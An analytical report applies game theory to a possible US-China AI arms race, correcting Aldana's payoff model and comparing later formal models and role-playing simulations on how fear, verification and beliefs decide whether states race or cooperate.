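# Changing the payoffs of an AI arms race: attempts to move rival states toward cooperation

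## How payoffs decide whether rival states race or cooperate

An AI arms race is a competition in which rival states hurry to build more powerful artificial intelligence, each partly because the other is doing so. Most writing on the subject focuses on the United States and China. A government in a hurry may skimp on safety, and a sufficiently capable but badly built AI could cause a catastrophe that also harms other countries. Both states might therefore be better off if both slowed down. But no world government can hold them to a promise to do so, and a state that slows down alone may end up at the mercy of its rival.

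Whether a state races or cooperates depends on its payoffs, meaning how good or bad it considers each possible outcome. Diplomats usually treat payoffs as fixed and look for terms that both sides can accept and check. Another approach is to try to change the payoffs, as when a scientist warns a president about losing control of AI, or a government renounces a weapon to calm its rival or offers to share the proceeds of the technology. If the attempt succeeds, the state will want restraint for its own reasons.

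Ehrik Aldana applied a version of this idea to AI in *A Theory of International AI Coordination*, a June 2018 essay in the Yale Review of International Studies. Aldana expected governments to end up in control of advanced AI, and pictured the United States and China each deciding whether to keep to a joint regime that would set, monitor and enforce safety standards. Aldana's proposals included shifting public or elite opinion toward recognizing the catastrophic risks of AI, and having a state ban AI weapons at home to signal that it was not seeking a military edge. Both proposals depend on the claim that a change in beliefs, without any change in technology, can move the two states from racing to cooperating. Elementary game theory is enough to test whether that claim is logically consistent.

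### Four games

Suppose each side can either cooperate, by keeping to a joint limit on AI development, or defect, by racing ahead instead. That gives four outcomes, which are written below with a side's own choice first. DC means that it races while its rival holds back, and CD means the reverse.

| Game | One side's ranking, best to worst | Its best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | DC > DD > CC > CD | Race, whatever the rival does |
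| Prisoner's Dilemma | DC > CC > DD > CD | Race, whatever the rival does |
| Chicken | DC > CC > CD > DD | Race if the rival holds back; hold back if the rival races |
| Stag Hunt | CC > DC > DD > CD | Hold back if the rival does; race if the rival races |

The Prisoner's Dilemma takes its name from two suspects whom the police question separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, so both inform, and both serve longer than if both had kept quiet. Two states with these preferences race, though both would prefer a mutual limit. In Deadlock, each state prefers an open race to a mutual limit, so diplomats have no shared interest in restraint to build on. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, passed on a warning that analysts too easily forget Deadlock, and should suspect it before asking why two states in conflict missed a bargain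 that both wanted.

In Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other. The worst outcome for both is mutual defection, where neither swerves. A driver who is convinced the other won't swerve therefore has to swerve, which rewards whoever looks more reckless.

The Stag Hunt comes from Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he will eat a little and the rest will go hungry. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doesn't trust the others to stay will chase the rabbit. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* defines an equilibrium as an outcome in which each side makes its best response to the other, so neither has a reason to change course. The Stag Hunt has two such outcomes, one in which both sides cooperate and one in which both race, and which one the players reach depends on whether they trust each other.

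Aldana's essay ranks the outcomes of a Stag Hunt correctly but wrongly describes cooperation as each side's dominant strategy, meaning its best choice whatever the rival does. A side that expects its rival to race prefers mutual racing (DD) to cooperating alone (CD), so it will race too. The error matters in practice because it makes cooperation in a Stag Hunt look assured, when two governments that both want restraint can still end up racing if each expects the other to race.

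### What goes into a payoff

Aldana builds each payoff from a benefit and a harm. Let *b* be the benefit a state expects from a successful AI, and *h* the harm it expects from a catastrophic one. Capital letters stand for the joint regime: *P* is the chance that the regime produces a beneficial AI, and *Q* the chance that it produces a harmful one. For a state racing by itself, *p* and *q* are the same two chances, and *r* is the chance that the rival's separate project produces a harmful AI. Finally, *d* is the state's agreed share of whatever the regime yields. In this simplified notation, a state's payoffs are:

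- **CC** = *P·b·d* − *Q·h*. The state gets its share of the regime's expected benefit, less the expected harm from the regime.
- **DC** = *P·b·d* + *p·b* − *Q·h* − *q·h*. It keeps its share and adds the whole expected benefit of its own secret project, along with that project's danger.
- **CD** = *P·b·d* − *Q·h* − *r·h*. It gets what it would have got under mutual cooperation, less the danger from the rival's project.
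- **DD** = *p·b* − *q·h* − *r·h*. It has only its own project to gain from and two dangerous projects to fear.

Aldana assumes that a catastrophe would hurt both sides equally, and that the expected harm is highest when both race and lowest when both cooperate, since racing states cut corners to finish first. Later formal models treat cutting corners as a choice instead of assuming it. Each state makes its own estimate of every quantity, so Washington and Beijing may disagree about all of them, including each other's chances of winning the race.

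The formula for CD, the payoff to a state that holds back while its rival races, includes no loss from coming second. The state still collects its full share of the regime's benefits, and its only loss comes from the extra risk of an accident. The omission is odd because coming second is the loss that people who favour racing talk about most.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gave the standard account of the security dilemma, in which much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe, even when it has no wish to threaten them. Britain before the First World War needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that large could also cut off Germany's trade and colonies. Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited (the CD outcome, in which a state cooperates and its rival defects) drives the dilemma more than anything else.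 A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, but one that could not will arm on a suspicion. He cites the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to let the Soviet Union take the lead for a while. Supporters answered that if the Russians got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain."

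The loss from being second concerns relative gains, meaning what a state gains or loses compared with its rival rather than in absolute terms. A government might expect AI to make its country richer regardless and still dread a world in which its rival's AI is a year ahead. Scholars dispute how much states care about relative gains, and this dispute bears most directly on offers to share benefits. Aldana invokes relative gains when recommending a ban on AI weapons, which is supposed to shrink the rival's "perceived relative benefits," but no term in the formulas represents them.

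The omission seems to explain a second error in the essay. Aldana presents a numerical example as a Stag Hunt between Actors A and B, but cooperation is dominant for both, so the example is not a Stag Hunt. If B cooperates, A gets 0.19 by cooperating and −4.81 by defecting. If B defects, A gets −4.91 by cooperating and −10.1 by defecting. Similarly, if A cooperates, B gets 2.71 by cooperating and 2.51 by defecting. If A defects, B gets −7.49 by cooperating and −10.4 by defecting.

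Different numbers would not easily produce a Stag Hunt, the most hopeful of the four games, because Aldana's formulas include no cost of falling behind. In these formulas, a state expects a net payoff of *V* (that is, *p·b* − *q·h*) from its own project and receives *W* from mutual cooperation. Switching from restraint to racing changes its payoff by *V* if the rival holds back and by *V* − *W* if the rival races. In a Stag Hunt, the switch must lower the payoff in the first case and raise it in the second. That can happen only if *V* is negative and *W* is lower still, which means that both states expect mutual cooperation itself to do them more harm than good.

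### A worked example

The example below is original to this report. It uses Aldana's formulas and adds one term, *L*, the loss to a side that holds back while its rival races. The numbers are invented to show how the mechanism works.

Two identical states each see a benefit of *b* = 10. A state racing alone expects a 0.6 chance of a beneficial AI and a 0.3 chance of a harmful one. Under a joint regime the chances are 0.8 and 0.1, and the two sides split the benefit equally. *L* is 4. Suppose that each state puts the harm of a catastrophe at *h* = 5. Then:

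- CC = 0.8 × 10 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 5 = 3.5
- DC = 4 + 6 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 8
- CD = 4 − 0.5 − 1.5 − 4 = −2
- DD = 6 − 1.5 − 1.5 = 3

The payoff order is DC > CC > DD > CD, which makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma. Changing only *h* gives the matrices below. Each pair of rows is one game, with A's payoff first in each cell.

| Perceived harm | A's choice | B cooperates | B races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
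| *h* = 2 | Cooperate | 3.8, 3.8 | −0.8, 9.2 | Deadlock |
| | Race | 9.2, −0.8 | 4.8, 4.8 | |
| *h* = 5 | Cooperate | 3.5, 3.5 | −2, 8 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| | Race | 8, −2 | 3, 3 | |
| *h* = 25 | Cooperate | 1.5, 1.5 | −10, 0 | Stag Hunt |
| | Race | 0, −10 | −9, −9 | |
| *h* = 35 | Cooperate | 0.5, 0.5 | −14, −4 | Cooperation is dominant |
| | Race | −4, −14 | −15, −15 | |

So Aldana's central claim still holds after the correction. Fear of catastrophe alone can move two states from a race both want, to a race both regret, and then to a situation where each would hold back even if the other raced.

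However, the type of game changes only when *h* crosses certain thresholds. With these numbers, it is Deadlock when *h* is below 4, a Prisoner's Dilemma between 4 and 20, and a Stag Hunt between 20 and 30. Above 30, cooperation is dominant. Tripling perceived harm from 5 to 15 would therefore leave both governments racing, while raising it from 19 to 21 would make a deal possible. Persuading leaders that a catastrophe is more likely has the same effect as persuading them that it would be worse, because the payoff depends on probability multiplied by harm.

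Leaders also have to believe that a joint limit would make them safer. Suppose they put the chance of a harmful AI under the limit at 0.3, the same as for a lone project, rather than at 0.1. Racing would then remain the best reply to a racing rival, however great the harm. A warning that AI is dangerous no matter who builds it or under what rules may therefore lead to despair or fatalism instead of a treaty.

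Persuasion can affect other terms in the payoffs besides fear. The next matrices change the size of the prize and how much a state loses by falling behind.

| Beliefs | A's choice | B cooperates | B races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 10, *h* = 15, *L* = 4 | Cooperate | 2.5, 2.5 | −6, 4 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| | Race | 4, −6 | −3, −3 | |
| *b* = 6, *h* = 15, *L* = 4 | Cooperate | 0.9, 0.9 | −7.6, 0 | Stag Hunt |
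| | Race | 0, −7.6 | −5.4, −5.4 | |
| *b* = 10, *h* = 25, *L* = 1 | Cooperate | 1.5, 1.5 | −7, 0 | Cooperation is dominant |
| | Race | 0, −7 | −9, −9 | |

At *h* = 15, lowering the perceived benefit from 10 to 6 turns a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt without making either state more afraid. At *h* = 25, the states are already in a Stag Hunt, and cutting the loss of falling behind from 4 to 1 makes cooperation dominant, so each state does best to cooperate even if it doesn't trust its rival.

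Cutting *L* makes restraint less frightening but doesn't reduce the temptation to win. In the Prisoner's Dilemma at *h* = 15, removing *L* altogether produces Chicken, where each side still does best by racing if its rival holds back. Jervis pointed out that when a breakdown of cooperation is the worst outcome for both sides, each has a reason to convince the other that it will stand firm, and the more frightened government gives way. Making leaders fear a race can therefore give their rival a way to pressure them.

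### Who can move the payoffs, and how

Jervis listed five ways to make cooperation more likely: raise the gains from mutual cooperation, reduce the losses from being exploited, reduce the gains from exploiting the other side, increase the losses from mutual defection, or raise each side's expectation that the other will cooperate. The last doesn't change the payoffs, but in a Stag Hunt it can determine whether a state cooperates. In the example at *h* = 25, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 40 percent likely to cooperate, and race if it thinks the chance is lower. A leader who publicly acknowledges the danger and offers to negotiate, as Aldana recommends in a Stag Hunt, is trying to raise the rival's estimate of the chance of cooperation above a threshold like this.

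In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985) examined three strategies a state can use against an arms race. It can act unilaterally, changing its own forces without waiting for the rival, for instance by shifting toward defensive weapons. It can bargain tacitly, tying its own arming to what the rival does without a formal agreement. Or it can negotiate, seeking an explicit agreement through formal talks. Which strategy works depends on each side's preferences and on how accurately each can judge the other. This is difficult because governments bluff, intelligence services miss things, officials misinterpret what they see, and leaders do not fully control their bureaucracies.

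Even a unilateral step that looks reassuring can have an uncertain effect. Downs and colleagues consider a state that builds defences that make each of its rival's weapons a tenth less effective. The rival might buy fewer weapons because each achieves less, or buy more because it needs more to do the same job. Its choice depends on how badly it wants what the weapons can do.

Unilateral steps also have a drawback, because, as Oye pointed out, a state that limits its own ability to exploit others often makes itself easier to exploit. Aldana's proposed ban on AI weapons has this drawback and another. Aldana recommends the ban for a Prisoner's Dilemma, but if it only eases the rival's fear of falling behind, it lowers *L*, which does not resolve a Prisoner's Dilemma. The ban would work only if it convinced the rival that winning is worth less, or if the rival were already in a Stag Hunt, where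 reassurance is enough. Aldana acknowledges that AI has many civilian uses. A rival may therefore reasonably doubt that a country that bans AI weapons while investing heavily in AI has given up very much.

Oye also describes how American negotiators in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks tried to teach their Soviet counterparts the logic of mutual assured destruction, the idea that each side is safer when neither can protect itself from retaliation. They wanted to change how the Soviets understood their own interests. A government that warns another about AI is trying to do the same kind of thing.

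### Why beliefs count for more than facts

The actual danger of AI will determine what eventually happens to everyone, but it affects whether leaders race or hold back only through their beliefs about the technology and each other. Jervis argues more generally that decision-makers act on how vulnerable they feel, which can differ from their actual situation. For example, Britain and France faced the same Germany between the wars, but France saw a greater threat and kept a larger army.

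States can also fail to consider mutual restraint at all. In 1903 a British army memorandum examined whether to build a railway toward Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, in competition with Russia. It described what would follow if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. Jervis notes that it never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

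Beliefs about the rival can do as much damage as beliefs about the technology. Suppose both states in the example put the harm at 25, which makes the game a Stag Hunt, but each thinks the other puts it at only 5. Each expects the other to race, so both race, and each gets −9 when it could have had 1.5. The psychologist S. Plous called this a Perceptual Dilemma and thought it described the later Cold War better than the Prisoner's Dilemma did. *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous 1985) drew on a survey of the United States Senate and of people standing in for the Soviet political elite. Each side appeared to prefer mutual disarmament to any other outcome but to believe that the other side most wanted to arm alone. *The Nuclear Arms Race* (Plous 1993) added a survey that asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate what Soviet and American leaders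 wanted.

If that diagnosis is right, reassurance should work better than threats. A second paper by Plous, *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1987), tested this in an experiment. Some subjects faced an opponent who took disarmament initiatives, and others faced one who carried on as usual. The initiatives drew significantly more cooperation from subjects in a Perceptual Dilemma than from those in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both groups stayed competitive when the opponent carried on as usual.

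The evidence that real governments were in this position is weaker. A senator who tells a researcher that he would most like both sides to disarm may be giving the socially acceptable answer, and stand-ins for Soviet leaders may not have shared those leaders' preferences. In at least one case, declassified documents support a different explanation. By May 1955 the Soviet Union and the United States seemed close to agreeing on the main terms of a disarmament treaty, but the talks failed. Later writers treated the episode as a Prisoner's Dilemma that better tactics might have solved. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, examined declassified American papers and concluded that the United States had not wanted an agreement at that time. The game was Deadlock, and domestic pressure to arm was a major reason. Soviet reassurance would not have solved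 the problem, because it was not caused by American misperception.

Evangelista's finding also casts doubt on the phrase "as the state sees it," because people within a state see different things. *A Theory of International AI Coordination* treats each country as a single calculating actor with perfect information about its rival's preferences. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) gives reasons to be careful even about assuming that the actor calculates. It reports a series of online survey experiments, begun in 2019, about whether to use nuclear weapons in an imagined war with Iran. The researchers found no general human approach to the question, since answers depended heavily on context and on the person. They caution against assuming that decision-makers follow one standard model of rationality. Survey respondents are not heads of government, but leaders may differ from one another too,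 so a change of leader may change a state's payoffs.

Aldana acknowledges other limits. The theory has only two players, although a third state could join the race and complicate any agreement. It needs quantities that nobody can measure, and Aldana doubts that even the governments concerned could put numbers on their own beliefs. It also assumes that the states play a single round. According to Oye, when states expect to meet again, they stand to lose future cooperation if they cheat. This helps in a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt, but in Chicken repetition may only encourage each side to build a reputation for refusing to back down. Repetition also helps only if one round does not change the stakes of the next. Aldana writes both that opportunities to coordinate on AI are continuous and that the first mover's advantage will be decisive. Leaders who believe the advantage is decisive will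 see the race as much closer to a single-round game.

This doesn't make the framework useless, but nobody can predict what a government will do by reading its payoffs off a table. The evidence has to come from cases in which someone tried to change the perceptions of a state's decision-makers. For each case, the questions are whether those perceptions changed, whether the government then behaved differently in what it built, tested, deployed or signed, and whether the change in perceptions caused the change in behaviour.

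Opinion can shift a lot without crossing a threshold that would change a state's choice, as in the campaign that raised perceived harm from 5 to 15. It can also shift in only one state. If state A comes to estimate the harm at 35 while state B still estimates it at 5, A will hold back and B will race. One racing state is less dangerous than two in this model, but people in A will tell their leaders that they have lost.

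Causation is the hardest of the three to show. Governments give up weapons because the weapons cost too much, don't work very well, or because an election is coming, and may later describe the decision as an act of conscience. The best evidence is internal papers, like those Evangelista had for 1955, that record what officials wanted before anyone had to defend it in public. Papers on recent decisions are still secret, so researchers have to rely on the order of events, leaders' own accounts of why they acted, and whether a more ordinary reason would have led to the same decision.

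## What models and simulation games predict when perceptions change

Aldana's formulas left out the loss from coming second. Newer models include it, so they are better suited to working out how far a government's perceptions must change before holding back becomes its best option. Their results differ, mostly because they make different assumptions about whether a state makes the world any safer by holding back while its rival races.

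### How much fear is enough

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every domain) can be in a state's own interest. Two of the seven authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely.

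In their model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of its superintelligence, which is a catastrophe for both sides. The authors take this figure from surveys of AI researchers. If a state that paused wins, there is no such chance. Four quantities then settle what each state should do:

- *C* is the feared cost of losing control. A safe win counts as 1, so *C* = 3 means that a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good.
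- *W* is the winner's advantage. A state that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − *W*, which is nothing at *W* = 1 and 0.3 at *W* = 0.7.
- *Δ* is the capability gap, or how far one state leads the other.
- *σ* is technological uncertainty. The larger it is, the less a lead or a sprint determines who wins.

The paper describes *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in its formulas *σ* controls how much speed matters, and one state or the other always develops superintelligence.

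Suppose the two states are level, the winner takes everything and *σ* is 0.1. Racing against a state that has paused then raises the chance of winning from 50 to about 82 percent. The paper's formulas give a state these payoffs:

- Both pause: 0.5
- It races and its rival pauses: 0.695 − 0.1226*C*
- It pauses and its rival races: 0.1824 − 0.1226*C*
- Both race: 0.425 − 0.15*C*

Pausing together beats racing alone once *C* passes about 1.6, but pausing alone beats joining the race only once *C* passes about 8.9. The next table gives the thresholds for other beliefs.

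| Beliefs of two level states | *C* needed to pause if the rival pauses | *C* needed to pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| *W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

When *C* is below the lower figure in a row, the states are in a Prisoner's Dilemma and both race ("Preemption" in the paper). When *C* is between the two figures, they are in a Stag Hunt ("Trust"). When *C* is above the higher figure, each state pauses whatever the other does ("Safe Harmony").

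If *C* rises from 1 to 1.5, governments with the beliefs in the top row will keep racing. At 2, they could keep to a joint pause, but each would need to be about 79 percent sure that the other was pausing too. At 5, each would need to be only about 20 percent sure. A state would pause without any trust only if *C* exceeded 8.9. So a campaign that raises fear can still help after the type of game has changed, because it reduces the trust that a deal requires.

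Persuading governments that winning brings less advantage can make a pause possible without making anyone more afraid. Two governments with *C* = 1 would race if they thought the winner took everything, but could agree to pause if they thought the loser would keep 0.3. They would still need to trust each other, because the bar for pausing alone falls only to 5.9. Convincing leaders that speed has little to do with who wins would lower that bar further. Doubling *σ* cuts a lone racer's chance of winning from 82 to about 68 percent and lowers the bar to 2.2.

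Many warnings concern the chance of a catastrophe rather than its size, and the model handles these badly because a single number sets both how dangerous racing is and how much faster it is. Raising the chance of catastrophe from 15 to 30 percent therefore also increases racing's speed advantage, and the threshold for pausing alone rises from 8.9 to about 21. But a government that hears a warning presumably doesn't conclude that racing has become faster. With the speed advantage unchanged, doubling the chance of catastrophe lowers the two thresholds to about 0.3 and 3.1.

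Even a warning that frightens both states equally may restrain only the one that is ahead. Suppose the frontrunner has an 88 percent chance of winning when both sides make the same choice, with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1. For any *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner then does best to pause and the laggard does best to race, a fourth world called Subversion. The frontrunner would still win about 62 percent of the time after pausing, while racing gives the laggard its only good chance of winning.

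The moratorium in this model is also milder than a full halt, because when both states pause, one of them still goes on to win safely. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, models a halt in which nobody builds superintelligence and the status quo continues. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, such a halt becomes stable once the chance of catastrophe reaches 10 percent. At a 15 percent chance, a catastrophe would have to be about 5.7 times as bad. That figure uses the status quo as its baseline. It becomes about 2.3 when measured from losing the race, the baseline Roussel and colleagues use, compared with 1.6 for their milder pause.

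Roussel and colleagues think *C* is rising, citing expert statements, polls and new government institutions since 2023. They don't estimate *C* for any government, and they treat it as one number that both states share.

### When one racer is enough to cause a catastrophe

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, an American policy research organisation, reach a less hopeful result with a simpler model. They use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks.

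Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The one that gets AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower one's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which covers the harm from loss of control, misuse and conflict between great powers.

The outcome depends on whether *c* is larger than (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), the amount a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25. Accelerating alone then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of winning a lead worth 8, so the gain is 2. If *c* is below 2, the countries are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If it is above 2, they are in a Stag Hunt, which the paper calls a coordination game. Fear has to exceed only the part of the first-mover advantage that accelerating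 alone would add, which is always less than half. This threshold is lower than the paper's frequent description of weighing the risks against the first-mover advantage suggests.

However, no value of *c* in RAND's model, even 100, makes restraint the best reply to an accelerating rival. Once one country accelerates, both suffer the full loss *c*, so the other would only reduce its chance of being first by staying slow. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, a state that pauses alone may still win, and its victory would be safe. Because pausing alone removes some of the danger, a state that is fearful enough will pause whatever its rival does. Which model is more realistic depends on whether a careful project could still beat a reckless one.

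Greater fear still helps cooperation in RAND's model. In the example, once *c* is above 2, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above 2/*c*. This threshold is 67 percent when *c* is 3 and 10 percent when *c* is 20. It keeps falling as *c* rises but never reaches zero, so cooperation becomes more stable but never certain.

The authors then let the countries play over many rounds. In each round there is a probability *p* that AGI does not arrive, in which case both countries collect interim returns from ordinary progress. Suppose each country fixes its pace in advance. Writing *m* for a country's interim return when both stay slow and *n* for its return from accelerating alone, mutual restraint is an equilibrium if:

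((1 − *p*)/*p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *m* − *n*

In the example with *c* = 1, the term in square brackets is 1. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any round, the payoff from restraint has to be only 0.11 higher per round than the payoff from accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to be 1 higher. This is the basis for the paper's claim that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in a given round. But the inequality supports that claim only while fear is low. Once *c* is above 2, the bracketed term becomes negative and the effect reverses. Countries may then hold back even though accelerating has a higher payoff in the meantime, and they are more willing to do so when they believe AGI is close, because the feared cost weighs more heavily against the interim returns.

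Countries can also threaten each other with a grim trigger, a strategy in which both stay slow until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. This can sustain cooperation if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and mutual restraint is better for both in the meantime than mutual acceleration. But a country can't punish cheating that it doesn't notice, and if the cheating produces AGI in the same round, the game ends before it can respond. The paper therefore puts great weight on verification. Its model also assumes that both countries see the same risks and rewards, so it can't represent a warning that persuades only one of them.

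### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two rival firms that can watch each other and respond. The firms care only about profit, although Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can change its development speed at any moment, from zero to a maximum. Safety research advances at a fixed rate below that maximum. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes further, a disaster may happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

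Pacing, in this model, means that the firms advance only as fast as safety does once they have reached its limit. Let *g* be the speed of safety research, with flat out equal to 1. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate *β*. The authors condense the danger of racing into a single rate of disaster and find two cutoffs:

- If the risk is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
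- If it is between that figure and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between them, both firms would rather pace, but a firm that slows down alone just loses its lead to a rival that will keep racing after it catches up. Above the upper cutoff, even a short period of safety is worth losing the lead.

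A high risk still doesn't guarantee restraint. Under the paper's pacing strategy, the leading firm keeps racing if its technology is already too far ahead of safety, because the danger continues during a pause and a long wait for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth. If governments reason in the same way, a warning that would have worked early may fail once the technology is far ahead of safety.

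In another version of the model, rivals learn about a new system only when its developer deploys it, some time after building it. A firm can race in secret during that delay and keep the lead it gains. At low risk, pacing fails however short the delay. At high risk, pacing can last whatever the delay, although joint racing also remains an equilibrium. In the middle range, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough.

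The firms can tolerate a longer delay when the danger is greater. With the numbers above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant risk, the longest tolerable delay is about 0.09 units of time when the risk is 0.6, and about 0.61 when it is 0.9. Fear and openness can therefore partly substitute for each other. The paper suggests that outside evaluators working inside firms could shorten the delay.

The cutoffs themselves don't apply to governments. The firms in the model lose only profits in a disaster, and both grow richer when they advance together. But a government may care about its survival or about staying ahead for its own sake.

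### Whether the race is already a Stag Hunt

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that well-informed states are already in a trust dilemma, another name for the Stag Hunt. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and care above all about survival. The paper accepts these assumptions and argues that they give a rival facing imminent, permanent defeat good reason to attack before the project is finished. A machine that could overpower a great power's military would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to overthrow their own government. Both states should therefore prefer that nobody races.

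(The paper's payoff table shows a trust dilemma only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell, which reverses the usual order.)

If this is right, fear of losing control and the winner's advantage rise together, though Roussel and colleagues let them vary separately. Leaders who are persuaded that winning is not decisive may therefore also stop worrying about losing control. With *σ* = 0.1, lowering *W* from 1 to 0.7 should make a joint pause easier. But if *C* also falls from 2 to 0.7, two evenly matched states go from a Stag Hunt back to a Prisoner's Dilemma.

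Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, saw the same link in 2024 but drew the opposite conclusion. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes his argument that governments alarmed enough to take safety seriously would also realise that a few months' delay could leave them behind permanently. He concluded that any arms control deal would be unstable. In these models, a warning about AI may raise *W* as well as *C*, and its net effect depends on which rises more.

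Katzke and Futerman also argue that no realistic commitment between states can change the payoffs when survival is at stake. They conclude that states should work on verification, which gives each side reason to trust the other without changing the payoffs. Their argument is convincing for public promises, their main example, because a government that thinks its survival depends on breaking a promise will break it. But a warning about AI, unlike a commitment, aims to change what a government thinks the outcomes are worth, as *The Manhattan Trap* itself tries to do.

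One of the paper's examples shows that trust alone can change a state's decision. The United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence that it builds. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own because the result would be either loss of control or Chinese dominance. The United States therefore builds. If something lowered the 20 percent to below 10, it would do better to hold back, even though it would value every outcome exactly as before.

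Real governments may not be well informed in this sense. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) contends that so far only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence, and that it could provoke Beijing into one. If so, China's leaders may not yet hold the beliefs that either side of this argument attributes to them, and American talk of winning could convince them that there is a decisive prize.

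### How knowledge and safety can backfire

Verification lets states learn more about each other, which doesn't always calm them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), an early formal model of AI races, covered teams that skimp on safety to win. According to Roussel and colleagues, it showed that knowing too much about a rival's progress makes a catastrophe more likely.

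This result differs from Fudenberg and Koh's, in which openness makes restraint easier, because the two concern different knowledge. A state that discovers it is nearly level with its rival learns how much it could gain by cutting a few corners, while one that discovers its rival is keeping to a limit learns that it can do the same without falling behind. Abraham and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager on how changing what rivals know can promote cooperation.

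Inspectors may struggle to prove that a state is complying without revealing so much that they endanger its security. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who blame the rarity of arms control on this trade-off. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is a favourable case, because a project to build it would need huge data centres that other countries could easily observe. They concede that this would change if developers learned to spread the work over many sites or to manage with much less computing power.

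Making racing safer can also raise the chance of catastrophe. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, suppose two governments level in the race, with *C* = 3, *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, are keeping to a joint pause. Researchers then cut the danger of racing from 15 to 5 percent without making racing slower. The fear needed for a joint pause rises from 1.6 to about 6.8, so both governments race, and the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 5 percent.

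Fudenberg and Koh find instead that faster safety research favours pacing. In their model, it raises the level of capability firms can safely reach, so firms that pace can grow faster. The effect of safety research on a race therefore depends on whether it mainly makes racing less frightening or restraint more rewarding. In a 2022 model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, delay has another possible benefit because it allows time to learn more about a risky technology.

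### What people do in simulated races

The players in these models respond to danger as soon as it outweighs what they stand to gain, but human players do so less reliably. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play two governments and two technology companies, typically from the United States and China. On each turn a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides where to direct its research effort, and it can keep either secret. A facilitator decides what happens next, often by rolling dice. A team that builds the most advanced AI in the game rolls to find out whether that AI is safe.

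Most groups knew the subject well. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI catastrophe. If expecting harm were enough to make players hold back, these players should have done so. In almost every game, the facilitator told the team about to deploy its most advanced AI that it could wait because of safety concerns, but no team chose to wait.

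Players rarely agreed to slow down or to develop AI jointly. When they did, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it was complying, and usually at least one was not. In quite a few games, the side about to lose attacked to stop the winner.

In almost every game at least one team advocated for AI safety, sometimes starting midway through, perhaps because its players had begun to see the risks. This often helped but did not ensure a good ending. Games often went better when players paused before reaching the most advanced systems. The facilitators also came to believe that good outcomes often required a guarantee that the losing side would keep its autonomy and values, which in Roussel and colleagues' terms would lower *W*. They did not know what would make a winner honour such a guarantee. They concluded that information and lobbying are not enough to change how governments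 and companies behave, and that incentives have to change too.

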